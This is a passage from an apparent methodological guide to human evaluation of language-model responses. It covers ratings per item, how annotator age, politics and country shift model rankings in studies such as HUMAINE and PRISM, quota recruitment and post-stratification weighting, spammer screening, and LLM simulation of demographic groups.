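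The results are mostly consistent once we account for what each evaluation tries to measure. Dorner and Hardt compare classifiers by how often they match the majority answer. For that target, *Forest vs Tree* also found that one or two ratings per item were best on four of its five datasets. Its large values of K are mainly for metrics that compare the full distribution of opinion, which a single rating cannot show.

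The exception for accuracy was the question about job changes, where K = 100 was best. It has 12 possible answers, and in the simulation the most common one gets only about 27 per cent of ratings on nearly every tweet, so one rating is a poor guide to the most common answer. Dorner and Hardt's proof covers only questions with two possible answers, and they leave questions with more as an open problem.

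In the follow-up, one rating per item (K = 1) was best on the toxicity data for accuracy, precision, recall and F1, all based on the majority vote, with or without batches. But for accuracy the best K was 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code, even though D3code has only two possible answers.

One possible reason is that these simulations also drew K responses from each model, so raising K made the models' majority answers steadier too, whereas Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one fixed answer per item. The number of annotators in the original data may also matter. The toxicity data has five annotators per comment, and when Pandita and colleagues cut DICES from 123 annotators to five, its results looked more like the toxicity results. K = 1 is therefore a sensible starting point for a majority target, but a team should test it on its own kind of data.

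A team that wants to know how people divide on each recipe will get only a rough estimate even from 20 ratings. If 60 per cent of people prefer the longer recipe, the standard error of the estimated share is 22 percentage points with 5 ratings, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100.

A ranking of models can be stable even when many individual verdicts are not. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the majority choices of experts and crowd workers in a dataset of pairwise preferences. The two majorities picked opposite winners in about one comparison in eleven, yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. This is limited evidence of stability because there were only six models. A team choosing between two models may be able to tolerate such reversals, but a team using the verdicts to find the prompts where one model fails needs more ratings per prompt.

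### What carries over to personalised responses

The simulations of the N and K trade-off concern agreement with human labels on subjects such as toxicity, safety and job tweets. A pairwise comparison of personalised recipes has no human labels for the systems to match, because the annotators' choices are the result. So neither the figure of 1,000 ratings nor the best values of K apply directly to such a comparison.

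Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their method to generated text by simulating the ratings that two systems' responses receive, without any gold standard, and comparing the two sets. An evaluation team would need pilot ratings of its own personalised responses to make the simulation realistic.

For win rates, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a more relevant estimate of the total budget. With 90 per cent power and the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of judgments needed is roughly

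n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50 per cent. A 56 per cent win rate needs about 731 judgments, and 1,000 judgments are enough for a win rate of about 55 per cent. For 52 per cent, the team would need about 6,600. Lee discards ties and assumes that judgments are independent, so a team whose annotators each judge many items will need more.

Personalisation can also limit the choice of K. If only the target user can judge whether a response pleases them, K is 1 whatever the simulations recommend. For stand-ins, items may be expensive because somebody has to collect a user's history and the annotators have to read it. If preparing an item costs as much as c ratings, the best K for estimating an average gap with a fixed number of annotators is

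K ≈ √(c × σ²E / σ²I)

where σ²E is the variance of the leftovers and σ²I that of the item effects. In the worked example, σ²E is four times σ²I. If an item costs a quarter as much as a rating, K should be 1. If it costs as much as four ratings, K should be 4.

K can vary between items. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to items with strong consensus, but does not test this. The approach seems sensible for measuring disagreement, though it may do little to improve a win-rate estimate. Lee shows that when all types of prompt are similarly informative, concentrating judgments on some of them has no substantial benefit. In either case, contested items should not count for more in the overall average just because they received more ratings.

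### A rule for choosing K

The team should settle the number of annotators first, then choose K according to the result it wants to report:

- For an average gap, a win rate or a ranking, use K = 1 for most items and have several people rate a small subset. With 1,000 ratings, the team could have 50 items rated five times and another 750 rated once. The shared items can reveal unclear instructions and show how much people disagree. If items are expensive, use the cost formula instead.
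- For agreement with a majority label, start with K = 1 if there are two possible answers and most annotators are likely to give the majority one. If there are many answers, or the systems' own responses vary from run to run, simulate larger values before collecting the ratings.
- For the spread of opinion on each item, use at least 10 ratings and preferably 20 or more. A design of 50 × 20 is reasonable if 50 items can cover the prompts and preferences that matter. If they can't, the team needs a bigger budget or a narrower claim.
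- For checking whether an LLM judge can replace annotators, *AltRA-Test* (2026) found three ratings per item sufficient for its own statistical test, and recommends at least 100 items.

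## How much annotators' backgrounds change the result

The sample-size calculations assume that annotators are drawn at random from everybody whose opinion matters, but they rarely are. Suppose the cooking team recruits thirty students because their university is nearby. The standard error then describes how much the result would vary between groups of thirty students, but not how much it would change with retired cooks, who might disagree with all of the students. Researchers who compare groups of annotators find differences between their average judgements, but they also find so much disagreement within each group that a person's age or politics is a poor guide to which response they will pick.

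### Age in the HUMAINE rankings

Petrova and colleagues designed HUMAINE to compare groups of people as well as LLMs. Their 23,404 participants covered 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effects of age, ethnicity and political affiliation. They then measured how far each of 28 LLMs moved from its overall rank when only one group's preferences counted.

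| Groups defined by | Average change in a model's rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second among the younger group and tenth among the older. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall, also came first among older people in both countries. A company that tested only young Americans would therefore have picked a different model from one that tested only older Americans. Older people also declared a tie for overall winner slightly more often, 12.5 per cent of the time compared with 9.7 per cent for the youngest group.

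Ranks can exaggerate small differences, because a model that is nearly level with its neighbours can move several places after a tiny change in its score. Magistral Medium was nearly level with Grok 4 and Grok 3 in the overall ranking, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Each group supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in about 130 to 190 of them. A win rate from 160 comparisons has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The statistical model makes these estimates more stable by using information from other groups, but ranks would still differ a little between groups even if every group had identical tastes. Petrova and colleagues don't report how much. They could estimate it by assigning people to groups at random and recalculating the ranks.

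The age effect is still probably real, because the shift for age was about twice as large as the shifts for politics and ethnicity. The groups were of similar size, so chance alone should have shifted all three by similar amounts.

It is less clear that age changed people's taste in responses. Participants chose their own topics, so the two age groups may have tested the models on different things, for example if older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology. Having both groups judge the same conversations would show whether their tastes differ.

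Combinations of attributes are even harder to study. Petrova and colleagues checked whether a group's tie rate matched the rate predicted from its members' separate attributes. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, about half of the variation came from particular combinations, and one combination's tie rate differed from the prediction by 8.5 percentage points. But some combinations had very few observations. Only 26 came from Black supporters of Reform UK, and a sample of that size has a standard error of about 6 points if the true tie rate is 10 per cent.

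All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and benefits if evaluators conclude they need large, carefully stratified samples. They have released the data, so researchers without that interest can check the result.

### Who gets to choose the model

PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues, had studied a wider range of countries two years earlier. Its participants were born in 75 countries and talked to 21 models from 2023, such as Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The model rankings are now only of historical interest, but the experiments on who chose the models are still useful.

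The ranking of models depended on where participants lived or came from. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 dropped four places among US participants, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model gained seven in Africa. The topic of conversation also mattered. Zephyr, an open model, did well when participants raised something controversial but not when they could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

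Some of these shifts must be noise. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 participants gave noisy results, with collective preference spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. The regional rankings came from dividing 1,246 people into subgroups, so if a model moves several places in one region's ranking, that is weak evidence that people there have different preferences.

A second experiment tested the consequences of letting a particular group decide:

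1. The researchers drew a sample of participants and found the model with the highest average rating among them. Some samples were representative, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over.
2. They imposed that model on a larger population and measured how well it suited them, using its average rating and how often people rated it highest.
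3. They repeated this many times, separately for the US and the UK.

Smaller groups of annotators more often chose a model that suited the population worse. When annotators all came from a single demographic group, their choice tended to leave people outside that group worse off. For the US population as a whole, 100 men made poorer choices than 100 people drawn from the full population.

A sample of 100 white people seemed to choose better for the whole US population than a representative sample of 100 did, but it chose worse for people who weren't white. This may be because white people made up most of the population, and a sample with more uniform tastes gives a steadier answer. If so, a narrow sample can improve the average result while harming the people it leaves out, and a team that reports only the average would miss that harm.

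The most popular model in the US sample had a 45 per cent chance of getting a person's highest rating. People usually saw four models, so choosing at random would give each a 25 per cent chance. No choice of annotators could therefore have found a model that most people preferred.

### Similar averages in five countries

Before building their Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a survey better suited to comparing countries, because people in every country judged the same responses. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or help talking to one's mother, and chose among four short responses to each.

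Three of the four responses differed in their values. For one type of prompt, one response favoured traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, one favoured reason and individual choice, and one balanced the two. For another type, the responses favoured economic and physical security, self-expression, or a balance of both. The researchers left the fourth response, an ordinary one from a Llama model, out of their main analysis.

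These two contrasts come from the World Values Survey, where they explain much of the variation between countries. But in this survey, the distribution of preferences looked much the same in all five countries, centred on the balanced response, with a substantial number of people leaning each way. The researchers suggest that everyday prompts may draw out national differences less than questions about God or abortion do.

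With 3,000 people per country, a lack of data can't explain the similarity. But the similarity applies only to these two contrasts, so people in the five countries could still differ in how much detail or warmth they like.

The spread within each country is harder to interpret. About 70 per cent of the prompts tested one of the two contrasts, so each person judged roughly seven prompts on each. If the three responses are scored 0, 0.5 and 1, the average score of a person choosing at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Two-thirds of such people would therefore average between 0.35 and 0.65, so a group choosing at random would also look mostly balanced, with some people on either side. Giving the same people a second set of prompts would show how much of the spread comes from lasting differences between them.

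Differences in study design may explain why PRISM and this survey seem to disagree about whether country matters. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues encouraged participants to talk about values and controversies, and participants judged responses to their own prompts. These conditions make national differences more likely to appear, but also harder to separate from the choice of topic.

### Group differences with a shared definition

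In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to testing whether giving annotators a definition removes any effect of background. They gave 1,095 people in the United States and Germany definitions of five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Each person then rated five responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for each quality, which produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-response pairs.

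The researchers fitted a single regression that included country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, and allowed for differences in how each person used the scale. The results are given as odds ratios. For example, an odds ratio of 0.82 for men means that men's odds of giving a higher rating are 0.82 times women's. The last column below converts each odds ratio into the rough percentage of that group who would agree that a response has the quality if 40 per cent of the comparison group did.

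| Quality | Group, and who they are compared with | Odds ratio | If 40% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men, with women | 0.82 | 35% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men, with women | 0.79 | 35% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives, with liberals | 1.28 | 46% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives, with liberals | 1.27 | 46% |
| Sensitivity | Black, with white participants | 1.58 | 51% |
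| Emotional awareness | Black, with white participants | 1.44 | 49% |
| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60, with 18–30 | 0.59 | 28% |

The 18 per cent difference in the first row is in the odds, although Ali and colleagues summarise it as men rating responses 18 per cent less toxic. In the example, that amounts to about five people in a hundred.

The table contains all seven significant results from 70 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce three or four. Three remain significant even after a strict correction for the number of tests: the differences in stereotypical bias by gender, sensitivity by ethnicity and helpfulness by age. But the helpfulness result is odd, because people over 60 did not differ significantly from the youngest group. That group had only 46 people, so the study can't show whether ratings of helpfulness fall steadily with age.

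Country again made little measurable difference. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, even though the Germans read translated responses. Gender, politics and ethnicity did make a measurable difference on some questions.

Ali and colleagues' definitions were only a sentence long. Toxicity, for example, meant language that shows rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines raised agreement but a short definition did not. Ali and colleagues' results therefore show that a short definition leaves room for group differences, many of which detailed guidelines might have removed.

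The study's prompts were unusually likely to reveal gender differences. They came from collections designed to provoke harmful or biased responses, and included hostile questions about women. One model without safety training wrote all the responses, and was sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Men and women have far less to disagree about in an everyday response such as a recipe. The researchers also say that conservatives, older adults and gender minorities were underrepresented.

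### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect models trained on the ratings. They fine-tuned seven small and medium-sized models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings produced less toxic responses than those trained on men's. Models trained on ratings of emotional awareness scored higher on that quality when the raters were liberal rather than conservative, and when they were white rather than Black. The gaps were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

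This result doesn't rank the groups. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware, so a model trained on their ratings learned from examples that met a different standard. The final scores came from GPT-4o-mini, and its judgements of emotional awareness may be closer to one group's than another's. Two human experts checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 85 per cent of them, but that doesn't show that Black or conservative participants would have agreed. A fairer test would have each group rate all the models' responses.

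The same study compared ways of handling disagreement between annotators before training on their toxicity ratings:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than taking majority votes. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the advantage could come from having more data, because keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many ratings as keeping one per response. The last row is even harder to interpret, because the researchers had to discard every response annotators disagreed about, which was about 85 per cent of them.

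The comparison with averaging is more informative, because averaging also leaves one number per response yet did almost as well as keeping every rating. A majority vote discards a strong minority view that an average would still reflect. But with about three ratings per response on a five-point scale, many responses have no majority, and how the researchers handled those could also have affected the result.

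These results are about training a model, so they don't show that majority votes make an evaluation choose the wrong system. They do support storing each person's rating, because a team that saves only the majority verdict can't later check whether one group disagreed with it.

### How groups can differ when membership says little

Ali and colleagues also measured agreement on toxicity within each group, using Krippendorff's alpha. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both men and women. Agreement was low even among people of the same gender, politics or ethnicity.

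A small example shows how this fits with differences between group averages. Suppose the cooking team asks 100 people under 35 and 100 people over 55 which system they prefer:

| | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 60 | 40 |
| Over 55 | 45 | 55 |

A wins among younger people and B wins among older people, so the team's conclusion depends on which group it asked. But knowing a person's age makes a guess about their choice only five percentage points more accurate. Guessing A for everybody is right for 105 people out of 200, or 52.5 per cent. The best strategy using age alone is to guess A for everyone under 35 and B for everyone over 55, which is right for 60 + 55 = 115 people, or 57.5 per cent.

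The effect looks smaller still when measured as a share of variance. If we score a preference for A as 1 and for B as 0, the group averages are 0.60 and 0.45, each 0.075 from the overall average of 0.525. The variance between groups is 0.075² ≈ 0.0056 and the total variance is 0.525 × 0.475 ≈ 0.249, so age accounts for about 2 per cent of the total.

Two people from the same age group would make the same choice about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for two people from different groups. Nobody could detect that difference from agreement rates in a small study.

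In a very small pool, individual taste matters more than age. A majority of three people drawn at random from the under-35s would choose B 35 per cent of the time, and a majority of three over-55s would choose A 43 per cent of the time. Replacing one student with a pensioner would make a pool of three look more balanced without making its result much more reliable. The team would need about 170 people in each age group to detect a 15-point gap between the groups with 80 per cent power, and more than 1,500 in each to detect a 5-point gap.

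### Predicting individuals from demographics

The evidence that demographics predict individual judgements poorly comes largely from attempts to imitate annotators with LLMs. Several researchers, including Hu and Collier, had questioned whether an LLM given a description of a person's background could accurately rate a text as that person would. The LLMs might have lacked information about how background relates to ratings, so Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained one to learn the relationship from real data.

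One study combined 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators from five datasets, covering the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment of texts. It trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, to predict how a particular person rated a particular text. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number for the person, or both.

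When the model had seen other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions, but each person's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number did not improve the predictions substantially further. When the researchers tested the model on people whose ratings it had never seen, its predictions were almost no better with demographics than with the text alone.

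The two results are consistent because demographic information in the first test mainly benefited people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about people like her.

This is good evidence against treating an annotator as a representative of a demographic group, but weaker evidence that groups have the same average. In the cooking example, even knowing the age difference exactly would raise accuracy by only five points, and a model learning from noisy ratings could easily miss the difference. The safety dataset had only 104 annotators, so very few people had any given combination of age, gender, race and education.

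The effect of annotators' backgrounds also depends on the subject. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the strongest effects when background matched the content, such as when LGBTQ annotators judged homophobic text. They also cite Jiang and co-authors, who found that attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. For the cooking team, asking whether annotators enjoy cooking may well be more useful than asking their age.

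### Expertise, language and familiarity with AI

Demographic questions are popular partly because recruitment platforms already have the answers. Three other parts of an annotator's background can matter as much, depending on the question.

Expertise matters when the judgement requires knowledge. Somebody who doesn't know that undercooked kidney beans are toxic can't notice that a recipe leaves out the boiling step, whatever their age or nationality. The graduate students who judged coding answers for an imaginary advanced developer had a similar problem. Experts and ordinary users occasionally gave opposite verdicts in *Whose Gold?*, which suggests that they may also want different things. An evaluation of accuracy needs people who can spot mistakes, but experts would be a poor substitute for beginners in an evaluation of what beginners like.

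When an evaluation covers more than one language, both the annotators and the responses may differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models in five languages, and some models' responses expressed more traditional and security-minded values in Hindi than in English. One Llama model's introduction to an essay about Wikipedia stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi. If Indian annotators judge responses in Hindi and Americans judge responses in English, a difference in win rates could come from the people or from the models. The researchers avoided this in their survey of people by having professionals translate a single set of responses.

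A team with multilingual users needs to know both whether speakers of different languages have different tastes and whether its system serves those speakers well. It can test the first with translated responses and the second with responses that the system writes in each language. HUMAINE and PRISM recruited only people who speak English, so their results can't be used to answer either question for users who don't.

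Familiarity with AI could explain some of the age difference in HUMAINE. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people may have a different idea of what an AI system should do. People who use chatbots daily may also have learned to dislike stock phrases or distrust a confident tone, which newcomers may find reassuring. If familiarity is the cause, older software engineers would judge more like young people than like other older people.

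When Kirk and colleagues surveyed PRISM's participants in late 2023, 28 per cent said they were very familiar with LLMs, 61 per cent somewhat familiar and 10 per cent not familiar at all. Only 7 per cent used them every day. Those shares have probably changed a lot since, so a team should ask its own annotators how often they use a chatbot and for what. The question takes a few seconds to answer and lets the team compare people of the same age who have different amounts of experience.

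### When background is likely to matter

How far background can distort a result depends on the gap between groups and on how badly the pool misrepresents them. With two groups whose win rates for A are p₁ and p₂, and a pool in which the first group's share is too large by Δs, the error in the overall win rate is

error = Δs × (p₁ − p₂)

In the cooking example, the gap is 15 points. If the users are half young and half old but 80 per cent of the pool is young, Δs is 0.3 and A's win rate comes out 4.5 points too high, at 57 per cent instead of 52.5. With a gap of 5 points, like the one for toxicity between men and women, a pool that is 70 per cent women instead of 50 per cent would move the overall result by only 1 point.

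The team can compare this error with A's lead. A 15-point gap between age groups cannot reverse the overall result if A wins 65 per cent of comparisons, however unbalanced the pool of annotators, but almost any real gap could if A wins 52 per cent. A can also win overall and still lose in one group, as it does among the over-55s in the example, so the team needs enough annotators from each group before it can claim that every group prefers A.

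The kind of task gives some idea of the gap to expect:

- For a narrow criterion with detailed guidelines, such as whether a recipe includes a boiling step, expertise probably matters more than demographics. This is an inference from the high agreement such guidelines produce, since none of the studies in this section tested groups on such a criterion.
- For a broad quality with a short definition, such as emotional awareness, differences of roughly 5 to 10 percentage points between groups are plausible. They may be larger when the responses concern the groups themselves.
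- For overall preference in ordinary conversation, age is the best-supported demographic difference, and it can change which of several close competitors comes first.
- For controversial subjects, country and politics deserve more attention than they do for everyday requests, although the evidence for country is noisy.

The team should start by recording the attributes that could plausibly affect annotators' judgements. For recipes, these include cooking experience, diet, allergies, religious food rules and how often people use a chatbot. Age is also worth recording because of the HUMAINE result. Adding a dozen more attributes would mainly create tiny subgroups and chance differences.

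None of these studies compared groups on personalised responses, and personalisation could narrow or widen the differences between groups. If a system gives terse recipes to people who like them and full ones to everybody else, differences in taste between age groups should matter less when people judge their own responses. But personalisation may work better for some people than others. If the system has learned mostly from young users, it may guess older users' preferences poorly, and the gap between the groups' win rates would then measure a failure of the personalisation instead of a difference in taste.

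## Recruiting the pool, weighting it and filling its gaps

If the cooking team takes the first hundred people who answer its advert, the pool will reflect who happened to be online that afternoon. The team can avoid this by deciding beforehand how many people to recruit from each group. It can then correct some of the remaining imbalance, but only by giving more or less weight to people who took part.

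### From a population to quotas

The team can plan its recruitment in five steps:

1. Name the population precisely enough that a recruiter knows whom to turn away. "Users" is too vague. "Adults in the UK who asked the assistant for short answers in the past three months" is clear.
2. Choose two or three attributes that could plausibly change people's judgements, such as age and cooking experience.
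3. Find out what share of the population each group makes up. The assistant's own records or a short survey of its users are better than a census, because the people who use a cooking assistant may not resemble the country.
4. Decide how precise the result has to be in each group, and calculate the minimum number of people from that.
5. Set a quota for each group, and keep recruiting until the slowest one is full.

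Extra attributes quickly become expensive if the team sets a quota for every combination. Petrova and colleagues avoided this in HUMAINE by recruiting for each attribute separately. They used three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK, for a total of 22 groups. Quotas for every combination would have meant 36 cells in the US and 60 in the UK. Under their design, a Hispanic Democrat under 35 could take part once for each of her three groups. The researchers left out gender, education and socioeconomic status, which they say may reveal further differences.

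### How many people each group needs

Suppose each person makes a single choice between A and B. When opinion is close to evenly split, the 95 per cent margin of error on a win rate is about 98/√n percentage points, where n is the number of people. The table shows the total number of people needed:

| What the team wants to know | To within 10 points | To within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One overall win rate | 96 | 384 |
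| A separate win rate for each of three age groups | 288 | 1,152 |
| The gap between two age groups | 384 | 1,536 |

Measuring the gap between two groups' win rates takes four times as many people as measuring one overall win rate to the same precision. Each group contains only half the people, which doubles the variance of its win rate, and the gap includes the errors of both groups, which doubles the variance again. The gap can also be smaller than A's overall lead. If it is half the size, measuring it with the same relative precision multiplies the number of people by four again, to sixteen times in all.

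Fewer people are needed if each person judges several pairs. If people's true win rates for A have a standard deviation of 15 points and everybody judges 20 pairs, the variance of one person's measured win rate is 0.15² + (0.25 − 0.15²)/20 ≈ 0.034, compared with 0.25 for a single choice. Every figure in the table falls to about a seventh, so 13 people would be enough to measure one group's win rate to within 10 points. The usual 1.96 multiplier is slightly too small for so few people, so 16 would be a safer minimum. Measuring a gap still takes four times as many people as measuring one win rate, and none of these figures includes uncertainty about the prompts.

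A team that can't afford the minimum for every group can merge some groups, or report only the overall result.

### Post-stratification with numbers

Suppose the team didn't set quotas and its 100 annotators are mostly young. Each makes one choice.

| Age group | Share of pool | Share of population | Win rate for A | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 70% | 30% | 60% | 0.43 |
| Middle-aged | 20% | 35% | 50% | 1.75 |
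| Older | 10% | 35% | 40% | 3.50 |

The unweighted win rate is

0.70 × 60 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.10 × 40 = 56 per cent

Post-stratification replaces each group's share of the pool with its share of the population:

0.30 × 60 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.35 × 40 = 49.5 per cent

A no longer leads. Weighting each person individually, as in the last column, gives the same result because each weight is the group's population share divided by its pool share.

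Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on ten older people. If one of them changes her mind, the weighted win rate moves by 3.5 points instead of 1. A standard approximation for the effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision, is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / 196.6 ≈ 51

The 100 annotators therefore provide about as much information as 51 would, and the standard error rises from 5 to 7 points. The 95 per cent interval around 49.5 runs from about 36 to 63 per cent. The team now knows that its 56 per cent partly reflected who took part, but it has not shown that B is better.

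Quotas would have avoided most of this loss. With a third of the pool in each age group, the effective sample size would be over 99. Petrova and colleagues similarly recruited groups of roughly equal size and then weighted the results to match census data. Equal groups are less efficient when one group is a very small part of the population. If half the pool comes from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, a pool of 100 has an effective sample size of about 55 for the overall result, although the team learns much more about the small group.

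HUMAINE's weighting also shows how to handle several attributes at once. Its statistical model gives each LLM a baseline score, plus an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group. The score for the whole population is

population score = baseline + (age + ethnicity + politics) / √3

where each term in brackets is the average adjustment for that attribute, weighted by census shares. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three attributes on the same scale as the effect of one. The model also pulls a group's adjustment towards zero when the data are thin, so it may understate a real difference in a group with few people. Adding the three terms also assumes that age makes the same difference to Democrats as to Republicans.

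### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting can't make up for a group that is missing from the pool. If the team had recruited nobody older, it would know only that young and middle-aged people contribute 18 + 17.5 = 35.5 points to A's overall win rate. Older people could add anything from 0 to 35 points, so the overall win rate could be between 35.5 and 70.5 per cent. The team could instead report a win rate of 54.6 per cent among young and middle-aged users and make no claim about older ones.

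The members of a group who take part may also differ from those who don't. Suppose the ten older annotators all came from an online recruitment platform and prefer A 40 per cent of the time, while older users who would never join such a platform prefer it 25 per cent of the time. If half of all older users would never join, A's true win rate is 32.5 per cent among older users and 46.9 per cent overall. Weighting by age still gives 49.5 per cent, because it treats the ten annotators as typical of everyone their age.

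Recording how often people use a chatbot might reveal part of this problem if the pool includes some older people who rarely use one. If it includes none, the team has to recruit differently, for example by telephone or through a community group.

### Screening by agreement

Some people who sign up for paid studies click through without reading. A common way to remove them is to calculate how well each annotator agrees with the others and drop the lowest scorers. This is risky when people are giving their own preferences, because it can also remove careful annotators with unusual taste.

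Suppose 14 annotators prefer A's style and 6 prefer B's. All 20 are careful, and each chooses their preferred style 90 per cent of the time. A 21st annotator chooses at random.

| Annotators | Average agreement with everybody else |
|---|---|
| The 14 who like A's style | 61% |
| The one who clicks at random | 50% |
| The 6 who like B's style | 36% |

If the team drops the six lowest scorers, it loses everyone who likes B's style but keeps the annotator who clicks at random. A's win rate then rises from 65 to 87 per cent.

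*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of screening on two sets of real ratings that still included the spammers. These were DICES, the chatbot safety data, in which 19 of 123 annotators were known spammers, and a survey of 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers, about their experiences at work. The researchers ranked annotators by average kappa and by two established reliability measures, then removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers.

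On DICES, removing the 2 to 4 per cent of annotators who scored lowest on kappa, or on MACE, another measure, identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody. On the survey, no method beat removing nobody. Once the researchers removed more than about 5 per cent of annotators, the average ratings drifted away from the genuine annotators' averages. Agreement screening was therefore safest when it removed very few people. However, 4 per cent of the DICES annotators is only about five people, so removing them leaves at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the data.

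Most spammers gave answers much like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, but many screening methods work best against random clicking. If 90 per cent of responses follow the request for a short answer, someone who always clicks "yes" will agree with a perfect annotator 90 per cent of the time. A careful person with a stricter idea of "short" could easily agree with the perfect annotator less often.

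Fleisig and colleagues found only two usable datasets, because researchers rarely publish the ratings they throw away. Some of the spammer labels could also be wrong, since they were inferred from checks on behaviour and attention.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, makes the stronger claim that high agreement requires eliminating divergent annotators or labels. That goes too far for criteria-based questions, since Röttger and colleagues raised agreement sharply with detailed guidelines, without removing anyone who disagreed. The warning is fairer for questions about personal preference, where annotators may disagree without having misunderstood anything.

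*NUTMEG* (2025) offers a statistical alternative, a model that tries to separate spam from disagreement shared within a subgroup. In simulations, the model recovered the correct answers for both a majority and a minority that had a quarter as much data. Its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22 per cent as spam rose from 0 to 25 per cent, and some items had too few minority annotators for it to distinguish disagreement from spam. It would probably be worse at preserving tastes that don't follow subgroup lines, such as a liking for long recipes.

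### Screening by effort

Attention checks are safer when they don't depend on which system a participant prefers. Petrova and colleagues had an LLM monitor conversations for one-word messages, repeated text and sudden changes of topic. Participants received a warning and advice the first time, and anyone who received three warnings was removed, which affected less than 1.6 per cent of the sample.

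The cooking team can repeat ten pairs later in the session, with the left and right responses swapped. Somebody who always clicks on the left will contradict himself all ten times. The team then has to choose how many matching choices to require:

| Minimum matches out of 10 | Random clickers who pass | Careful annotators who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17% | 5% |
| 8 | 5% | 18% |

The last column assumes that careful annotators repeat 85 per cent of their choices. Neither cut-off is good enough alone, so the team should combine repeated pairs with other evidence, such as answers given faster than anyone could read the responses.

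Repeated pairs won't catch someone who answers "yes" to every question about criteria, since those answers are consistent. To catch them, the team can plant items with an obvious answer, such as a 400-word response full of anecdotes to a user who wanted a short response. Genuine annotators sometimes fail a check for innocent reasons, so one failure shouldn't exclude anybody. The team should set its exclusion rule before looking at who preferred which system.

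### Asking a language model to answer as a missing group

If older annotators are hard to recruit, the team may be tempted to have an LLM judge the responses "as a 68-year-old woman with a college degree". Researchers call this demographic or sociodemographic prompting. It costs very little, and the team can simulate as many annotators as it likes.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested the method on 23 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. The models rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. The researchers took the probability that a model gave to each of the five answers and compared it with the ratings of real people from the group in the prompt. Their similarity score is

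s = 1 − EMD/4

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one set of ratings into the other, multiplied by how many scale points it has to travel. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

In one example, four women rated an angry comment about laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one the top. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B put 84 per cent of its probability on "not offensive at all". The distance between its prediction and the women's ratings is 1.30, so s is about 0.67. The model predicted the most common answer but missed the disagreement.

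Without any demographic prompt, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile helped 10 of the 11 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. It made almost no difference on average to the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind a team would normally use as a judge, but there were small improvements for White annotators and men, and losses for women and for Black and Asian annotators. The largest loss for a single attribute was on offensiveness, where telling a model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to real Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30 per cent of the model's probability one scale point further away.

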